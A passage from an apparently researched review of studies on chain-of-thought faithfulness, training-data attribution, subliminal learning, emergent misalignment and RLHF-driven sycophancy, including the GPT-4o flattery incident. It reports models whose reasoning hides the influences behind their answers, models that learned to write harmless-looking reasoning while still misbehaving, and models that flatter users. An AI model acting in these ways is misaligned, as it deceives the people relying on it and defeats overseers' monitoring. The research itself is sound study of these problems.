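| The model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
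| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. Suppose the reasoning notes the professor's opinion, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's option. The second grader would count this as faithful, but Claude might not, so the professor hint is among the least acknowledged in Claude's column and among the most acknowledged in the second grader's.

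A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third grader that only looks for phrases. On the professor hints, two of the graders agreed hardly more than chance, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the grader's definition, and rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

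Chance also affects step 3. The hint that the model had previously chosen an option changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the hint that gave an answer obtained without permission. Any added sentence can change a model's answer to a difficult question, and some of those changes will be to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would be accurate. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens, and the correction could be largest for the hint with the lowest score.

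### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Reasoning models produce both reasoning and a final answer, and a user may read only the answer. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. The gap was widest for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, at 97.8% and 3.0%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 93.0% and 0.0%. Qwen3.5-27B had a much smaller gap, at 99.3% and 79.9%.

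In a follow-up, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the hinted option:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The evidence does not fully support Young's description of the omission as suppression. The reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances than a short answer to contain a matching word. Some of the words, such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", are also common in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. Neither problem can explain why GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in its 819 answers. Anyone who reads only those answers would learn nothing about this kind of influence.

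### Searching for biases that the reasoning omits

Hints test whether a model reports an influence that researchers have just inserted. Assumptions from training are different, because nobody knows in advance what they are. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for them that needs no access to the model's weights. It looks for unverbalized biases, which are features of the input that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its reasoning. The search has five steps:

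1. Sort the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar cases and take three from each. Ask a language model which features of these 30 cases might sway a decision. It does not see how the model under test responded.
2. For each feature, have a language model write two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without. A judge model rates whether anything else changed, and the search drops features with too many unsuitable pairs.
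3. Run the model on the original applications, and drop any feature that it already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. Run the model on the pairs, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage. Drop a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.
5. Report the remaining features whose effect is too large to put down to chance, using a stricter threshold the more features there are to test.

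Step 5 relies on the direction of the changes, because random variation should turn rejections into approvals about as often as the reverse. If mentioning a religion turned 70 rejections into approvals and 30 approvals into rejections among 1,000 applications, the imbalance would be evidence that the mention raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points. This deals with the chance variation that made Cuccarese's stock rankings hard to interpret.

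Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 cases), approve loans (2,500) or admit students (1,500). The search found unverbalized biases linked to gender and to race or ethnicity in all three tasks, and all of them favoured women or minority applicants. It also found some that earlier researchers had not looked for:

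- In hiring, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it.
- In lending, three models favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English.
- Also in lending, two models favoured applications in a formal tone.

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. For about a third of them, the 95% confidence interval included zero.

Two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Each reads like an ordinary financial argument by itself, and only comparing them reveals that something other than the stated reasons changed the decision.

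The researchers tested the search by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalize certain features. The search detected 85% of these biases. But it can only find features that the language model proposes in step 1, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that these unintended changes could partly explain the direction of the race and gender effects.

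The search also counts a dismissal as a mention, so it doesn't report a feature that changes decisions while the model repeatedly writes that it doesn't matter. Such a denial could mislead a reader more than no mention at all. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on applicants' backgrounds and, in the loan task, sometimes dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

### Why learned assumptions may be harder to report

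Training a model to reason seems to make it more open about hints. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for standard models. Arcuschin's team looked for the same improvement on the loan task by comparing QwQ-32B, which writes long reasoning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard chatbot built from the same pre-trained model.

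| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Features that significantly changed decisions | 107 | 99 |
| Of these, features the model cited often enough to pass | 104 | 96 |
| Unverbalized biases | 3 | 3 |

Both models had unverbalized biases about race or ethnicity. The standard model also had one in favour of a formal tone, and the reasoning model had one in favour of women. Reasoning training seems to have changed which biases went unmentioned without reducing their number. But with only three such biases per model, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

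The 97% of features that each model cited is not comparable with the 59% for planted cues, because a feature counts as cited if the model mentions it in more than 30% of the relevant responses. The model could leave it out of most of them.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that planted cues are easier to report because they are explicit. A hint is text in the prompt, so the model can copy it into its reasoning. A learned association between a name and creditworthiness is in the weights, and no sentence in the prompt describes it. The model can quote the name without revealing what it associates with it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

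*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers gave 15 open models questions on contested matters, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with information about the user's views. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the same views. Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's views.

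The models could generally make the inference: when Gema and colleagues asked 11 of them directly which side the material suggested, each was right more than 80% of the time. The summaries were still clearer than the raw material, which may explain part of the gap. Even the raw material was in the prompt, so the experiment shows only that influences become harder to report as they become less explicit. An assumption that the prompt doesn't describe at all would be less explicit still.

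Attempts to train models to report influences show a similar pattern. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. In one setting, the change removed a planted cue, and in the other, it produced a related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most.

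Training improved the predictions by 35 points for planted cues but only 2 points for related questions. The two scores use different measures, so the comparison is approximate. The gains for planted cues also did not carry over to cues that pointed away from an option instead of toward it. The training may therefore have taught the models to report a familiar kind of cue more than to describe their reasoning in general.

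### The dispute over whether reasoning explains an answer

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- Each step must affect the conclusion, so that replacing it with its opposite would matter.
- The conclusion must depend on the stated reasons, and not on others that the text conceals.
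- The explanation must include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The steps should meet ordinary standards of sound reasoning.

The last condition is doubtful, because a faithful account of a mistake would contain the mistake. Barez and colleagues themselves say it is not strict. The third condition is the most important for hidden influences, and it is also the one models most clearly fail in the hint test and the search for unverbalized biases.

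They expect these omissions to continue because many parts of a language model compute at the same time, whereas text presents one step after another. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a memorized pattern for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer. But it shows how a model can give a common explanation from its training data instead of describing what it did.

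Many researchers nevertheless treat the reasoning as a reliable record. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's internal computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more computation when they answer also made them mention hints more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings, so some omissions may result from tight limits on length.

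Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to favour one interpretation of a question, and that interpretation might then lead to the professor's answer. The written steps would be part of the cause, and correcting one of them could correct the answer. But this defence of written reasoning helps less with hidden influences, because the omitted hint is what an investigator wants to find.

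A second reply is that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Someone watching for misconduct can catch it if the model reveals its plans often enough, even if the model doesn't describe every influence on every answer. This argument is strongest for complex plans, which a model may be unable to carry out without writing down intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues accept this argument and recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring. They also cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized during training for suspicious text learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

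The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, Barez and colleagues don't claim that it is useless, and both recommend checking it with other methods. An investigator can treat a stated influence as a lead, remove the relevant feature from the input and see whether the answer changes. Reasoning that mentions no influence from training is very weak evidence that there was none.

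## Can an answer be traced to particular documents?

The first disagreement among the four views is over whether an answer has identifiable sources. If a few dozen documents account for most of an answer, a ranked list explains it, and a developer can read and delete those documents. If the influence is spread across millions of documents, those at the top of the list account for a tiny part of it and may be hardly more responsible than thousands of others that scored slightly lower. Grosse and colleagues' 2023 results fell between these cases, since a small fraction of the texts held most of the influence but no single text came close to explaining a sentence. Later work suggests that how concentrated the influence is depends heavily on what the model is doing.

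### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison between factual answers and reasoning. The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million pre-training documents of 512 tokens each with EK-FAC. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and worked through 40 simple mathematics problems in written steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations.

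A document containing the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model, by piecing it together from separate documents, and never with the larger one. The sample did contain relevant answers, since the researchers found steps of the solution to 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in lower-ranked documents.

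The documents that ranked high for mathematics showed how to do the calculation. For the slope problems, code or a formula for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. Documents that scored high on one slope problem also tended to score high on others with different numbers, while scores on different factual questions were mostly unrelated. To check whether similar wording explained this pattern, Ruis and colleagues tried questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

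Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, after an adjustment for how much information each answer contained. Influence on reasoning could still be more concentrated, because concentration depends on each document's share of the total. If the top document contributes 10 units out of 100 to a fact and 2 out of 10 to a calculation, its contribution to the calculation is smaller but its share is twice as large. In the larger model, the top documents held a somewhat larger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it. They also warn that the difference could be noise, because the top document for the problem with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that problem.

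Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pre-training text, which is the main weakness of their study. The sample may have missed rare documents that strongly influence reasoning, in which case the models would depend on a few sources after all. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare texts to subtract small numbers. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the answers.

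### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by scoring all of their 8-billion-parameter model's training data. As with Wikipedia sentences, keyword search (BM25) was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact. At least one of BM25's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact for 85% of the questions, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But one more training step on a TrackStar passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a BM25 passage.

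BM25's occasional wrong choices do not explain this. In the Wikipedia test, the researchers also trained on sentences already labelled as stating the fact, which raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's selection. Text that states a fact can therefore do less to make the model repeat it than text that doesn't.

When a fact's two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. For example, the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned nothing about the person and bases its answer on associations between names and nationalities.

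An investigator would want to find a hidden assumption like this, and the ranked list gives a useful hint of it but doesn't identify its source. A model would presumably learn from many texts that a name is Ethiopian, and the professor's biography is just the one that scored highest.

Other top passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

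Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key said "comedian". Most of the top passages for the 1,592 answers matched only partly or not at all, which again suggests the model was guessing.

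Tracing facts may become easier as models improve. In Chang and colleagues' study, influential passages contained the fact more often for models with more weights and more training. Ruis and colleagues' results from a larger model seem to contradict this trend, but they asked more obscure factual questions.

### Removing a property and looking for it again

Neither study knew in advance which texts had taught the model its answers. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which they would know:

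1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and split the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. The removed sentences seem to have taught the model these answers.
4. Score about 5 million training sentences with each method, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring ones have the property.

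In the main version of step 4, the score measures how much more a training sentence supports the right test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than the wrong one, "The boy hurt herself". Taking this difference cancels out influence on everything the two test sentences have in common.

The models were small, with at most 356 million weights, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows results for four grammatical properties with the largest amount of text. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

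| Right and wrong example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
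| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four properties, but its success rate ranged from 30% to 86%. Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly because the test sentence contains the word to look for. It matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse on the other two properties.

Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", so the figures understate how often the methods found something useful. Even for a narrow rule of grammar, there may be no clear line between relevant and irrelevant training sentences. For reflexive pronouns, K-FAC found the property more often in models trained on less text, while for the other properties the amount of text made only a modest difference.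 Sindlinger and colleagues note that the models trained on more text drew on a wider range of related constructions for reflexives, which is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence becomes more abstract in larger models.

Without the subtraction in step 4, the methods found far fewer sentences with the property for reflexives and for words like "anymore". This is a practical problem because an investigator with one strange answer may have nothing to subtract. If a model writes "she" after a sentence about a nurse, "he" is an obvious alternative, but a page of biased career advice has no single counterpart.

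Facts were harder to trace than grammar. The researchers started with a test of 7,731 facts and kept the 3,221 whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence they could find with both names, and sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. A model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. A model trained on the filtered text still got 398 of those 659 right, or 60%.

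The model probably still got some of these facts right because the search missed texts with unusual spellings, or because the test was multiple-choice and the model could guess from how common an answer was. But if a model gives the same answer without the texts that state it, those texts don't fully explain the answer.

For facts that did depend on the removed sentences, at most 26% of the methods' top ten sentences contained both names for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the names. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This was partly an artefact of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight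 when the sentence contains little else.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

In all the cases so far, an influential text had some visible connection to the answer, even if only a shared first name, but subliminal learning can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title attributes the effect to a fine-tuning method that uses relatively little computation, describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trains on these lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

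Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student picks up the trait if it shares a base model with the teacher. To explain how this works, the paper cites evidence that the instruction given to the teacher has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

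Nobody reading the number lists could find the source of the preference. Attribution should do better, because its scores depend on gradients rather than meaning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, using three animals for each. They scored the number lists in several ways, trained new students on only the highest- or lowest-scoring parts, and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal. They repeated every training run ten times.

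EK-FAC worked well for Qwen2.5-3B with a preference for dogs. Training on only the 30% of number lists with the highest scores produced the full preference, and so did letting the student learn only from the highest-scoring 10% of individual tokens. With the same model and a preference for elephants, the scores separated influential from uninfluential data much less clearly. In Olmo 3 7B, scores for whole lists were of no measurable use except for the dog preference.

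Token scores were more reliable than list scores, probably because the trait depends on a few tokens scattered over many lists. Earlier work had identified likely candidates, called divergence tokens, by running teachers with different favourite animals on the same text and noting where they would choose different numbers. About 10% of the tokens in the lists were divergence tokens. Selecting them usually worked better than EK-FAC, but it requires a set of teachers with other preferences, and an investigator can't build that set without knowing what trait to look for.

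In some settings, the EK-FAC scores were plainly wrong. The tokens with the most negative scores should have weakened the preference, but they produced it about as strongly as those with the highest scores. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why the methods worked in one case and failed in another.

Even a perfect attribution score might not explain a model's answer. It could correctly identify the numbers in the training data that made a model prefer dogs, and a developer could delete them, but reading them would reveal nothing about dogs. Methods that examine the model's weights are better suited to explaining such a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify the trait from how fine-tuning changed the student model's weights, without using the training data.

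### Deleting examples of bad advice

Kowal and colleagues tested their scores for emergent misalignment by deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining, but half of their data was harmless. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, made the problem harder by using only harmful examples. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. A judge model then rated about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions as misaligned. Next, they deleted a fifth of the examples, using different methods to choose which ones, and trained 12 new models for each method.

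| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

The scores contain information, since deleting equal numbers of harmful examples moved the result in opposite directions. Their ranking was also correct well below the top of the list. When the researchers trained separate models on each tenth of the data, those trained on higher-scoring tenths tended to be more misaligned.

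But the misalignment is hard to trace to particular examples. After the researchers deleted the 1,180 most influential ones, almost nine-tenths of the misalignment remained. Training on 5% of the data could produce as much misalignment as training on all of it, even when they chose that 5% at random. Many different small sets of examples are each enough to produce the misalignment, so hardly any of them is necessary. A ranked list can show which examples are most potent, but if others can take their place, it can't show which ones the behaviour depends on.

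Paulo and colleagues also compared models from three families. Scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores, and the most influential examples differed between models. This limits what an outsider can learn about a commercial chatbot by tracing its behaviour in an open model, even if both trained on the same texts, which is unlikely.

### Web texts that do not produce the behaviour

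Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen something a model has already learned, such as how villains talk. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace this back to pre-training. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison models on good advice in the same fields. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were stronger in the misaligned models.

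Some of these features could cause misalignment by themselves. One in Gemma 3 27B activated on requests for an assistant to become "uncensored" or "evil". Adding it to the activations of a well-behaved model made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice produced at most 35%. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features, using an open corpus as a stand-in for the models' own pre-training data. The top documents contained recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful plans. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, which weakens the case that they were the source of the behaviour. When a language model turned the same content into pairs of instructions and responses, fine-tuning on those pairs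 clearly changed behaviour, even in other models.

The stories may still have helped form the feature in pre-training, even if they couldn't strengthen it later. Like Kowal and colleagues' vector filter, Vetter and colleagues' ranking of documents by activation doesn't estimate any effect of training. But the experiment does show that resemblance is poor evidence of effect, because two versions of the same content had different effects. Either the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing caused the difference, and putting human-written text into the same format would help show which.

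### Why scores may not predict deletion or rewriting

An influence score may not match the effect of actually deleting documents, partly because the model can learn the same thing from other texts, as the studies of bad advice and of facts show.

Another reason is that most methods compute gradients only on the finished model. If the model learned a fact thoroughly early in training, the texts it learned from have small gradients by the end, so these texts can score low because the model learned the fact so well. Chang and colleagues think this partly explains why, for the most common facts (those with at least 10,000 mentions), fewer of the top passages stated the fact.

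A training sentence can also score high only because it shares a feature that isn't under investigation with the question, such as topic or length.

Rewriting a document is further removed from what the score measures, because it replaces one gradient with another and the original score contains no information about the new one. Vetter and colleagues found that rewording a document can change its influence even when the meaning stays the same. Removing an objectionable claim may not remove the document's influence either, as subliminal learning shows. Weckbecker and colleagues cite work by Gisler and colleagues in which traits passed from one model to another even through paraphrases.

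Still, in many deletion tests, influence scores identify important examples better than chance. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed the examples with the highest influence and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. Every score-based deletion test described here used fine-tuning data, where a few thousand examples have a large combined effect. Chang and colleagues thought such a test would take too much computation for pre-training.

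### Noise in retraining

Retraining is not a perfect standard of comparison either, because its results vary with random choices such as the order of the texts.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared models trained on a full set of texts with models trained on the same texts after sentences containing reflexive pronouns were filtered out. They trained each pair of models only once, with the same starting weights but a different order of texts. With 68 million tokens, the full model got 276 reflexive-pronoun questions right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 312 right that the full model got wrong. Most of these differences must have some cause other than the missing sentences. With 5.6 billion tokens, the result was much clearer, with 354 questions that only the full model got right and 103 that only the filtered model did.

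The Wikipedia facts have a similar problem. The filtered model lost 261 facts and gained 158. Some of the gains have a plausible cause. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. If the other gains were due to chance, many of the losses probably were too. The test would then have required the attribution methods to find the source of answers that the removed sentences had not taught, which would make the methods look worse than they are.

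More runs reduce the noise, but not enough to test a single document. Suppose the share of misaligned answers varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers train n models with a document and n without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

5 × √(2/n)

When researchers compare the share of answers showing a given trait between models trained with and without certain documents, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points with one training run of each version and 2 points with 12 of each. Twelve runs of each can therefore just about detect a difference of 5 points. If deleting one document changes the share by 0.05 points, reducing the standard error to half that size would take 80,000 runs of each version. Unless a web page has an unusually large effect, researchers can't practically test a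 claim that it caused an answer, and can only test claims about groups of documents.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would delete documents from the pre-training corpus and retrain. Researchers would choose several kinds of answer, including a common fact, a rare fact, a calculation and an assumption such as "nurses are women". For each answer, they would rank every document in the corpus by estimated influence, delete the top 100, then the top 10,000, then the top million, and train several models from scratch after each deletion. For comparison, they would also delete equal amounts of text at random and by keyword search.

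If deleting a few hundred high-scoring documents made an answer much less likely, while the other deletions did not, attribution would have found the answer's source. If the answer stayed likely until the deletions had removed a large part of all text on the subject, it would have no particular source, and a ranked list could at best give examples of what the model had learned from. A low score for the method would not by itself show that an answer has no particular source, since the method might have scored the documents badly. One check, suggested by the filtered models of Sindlinger and colleagues, is to delete all text on the subject, whatever its score, to confirm that the answer depends on that text at all.

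Adding rewritten versions of the top documents would help identify what in them mattered. One set could express the same assumption in different words, and another could reverse the assumption, for example by making the nurses men, while changing as little else as possible.

Existing evidence suggests the result would differ between answers. Rare facts seem the most likely to have a few identifiable sources. Calculations seem to draw on documents that show a method shared by many problems. A general assumption about nurses probably resembles the guess about Alemayehu Shumye, in that a very large number of texts each contribute a little, but no one has tested this by deleting texts.

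The experiment is practical for small models. All of Sindlinger and colleagues' work, including failed runs, took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time. But small models may rely more on texts that closely match the answer, so a clear result for them could be wrong for the much larger models people use.

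## Do preset assumptions come from human feedback or from earlier training?

Even if nobody can trace an assumption to particular documents, researchers may still be able to tell which stage of training it came from. Knowing the stage could help developers, because each stage has its own data. Recent tests on open models suggest that much of their flattery is present before preference tuning begins, although preference tuning is usually blamed for such habits.

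### How preference tuning can install an assumption nobody chose

In RLHF, the reward model is the network that learns to predict which of two answers a rater will pick. It gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks A over B:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the picks in the data as probable as possible.

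When a rater chooses between two answers, the choice shows which one the rater preferred but not why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not that the student prefers names that come early in the alphabet. The standard formula for learning from choices treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. If winning answers tend to be accurate, long and agreeable, the reward model may reward all three qualities, even if the raters cared only about accuracy.

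The next step is to train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers A and B differ only in that A agrees with the user, and raters pick A 55% of the time. The reward model then scores A about 0.2 points higher. A model that was equally likely to write either answer before this training will write A 55% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.1 and 98% if β is 0.05. A slight preference among raters can therefore become an almost fixed habit in the model. DPO has the same solution.

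According to the theorems in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. For example, if half of the model's answers agree with the user but 70% of its top-scoring ones do, training will increase agreement. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the raters. The paper also proposes a correction that stays as close as possible to ordinary RLHF while preventing sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but this doesn't reduce any sycophancy the starting model already has.

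### Raters who reward agreement

The usual explanation is that people like answers that agree with them, so training on their choices teaches models to agree. One of its main sources is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to Yang and colleagues, that paper found sycophancy throughout the commercial assistants of the time, and both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Yang and colleagues add that later papers often repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

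The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI wrote that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users in trials reacted favourably. The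 trials had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both measured what users liked at the time.

This is good evidence that a change in the reward can make a large commercial model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence of where the tendency came from. If one reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, the model already had some tendency to flatter, and preference tuning had been reducing it. According to the description Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI's training also included supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers, so the earlier tendency could have come from there or from pre-training. The explanation is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check it.

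### What preference data contains

Researchers knew to look for sycophancy. Other preferences may be hidden in the data without anyone having thought of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, presented at ICLR 2026, describe a way to find them in three steps:

1. **Find how the answers differ.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
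2. **Describe the features.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate with the feature.
3. **Relate the features to the choice.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

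For a feature with value z and a difference in length ℓ, the regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

where a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. The term for length is there because raters often favour longer answers, and without it many features would just be stand-ins for length. Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The most worrying results came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the second. Headings, lists and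 bold type raised the win rate by 19 points.

Some preferences in other datasets could teach a model things that no rater meant:

- In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. A model could learn from this to sound confident whether or not it knows the answer.
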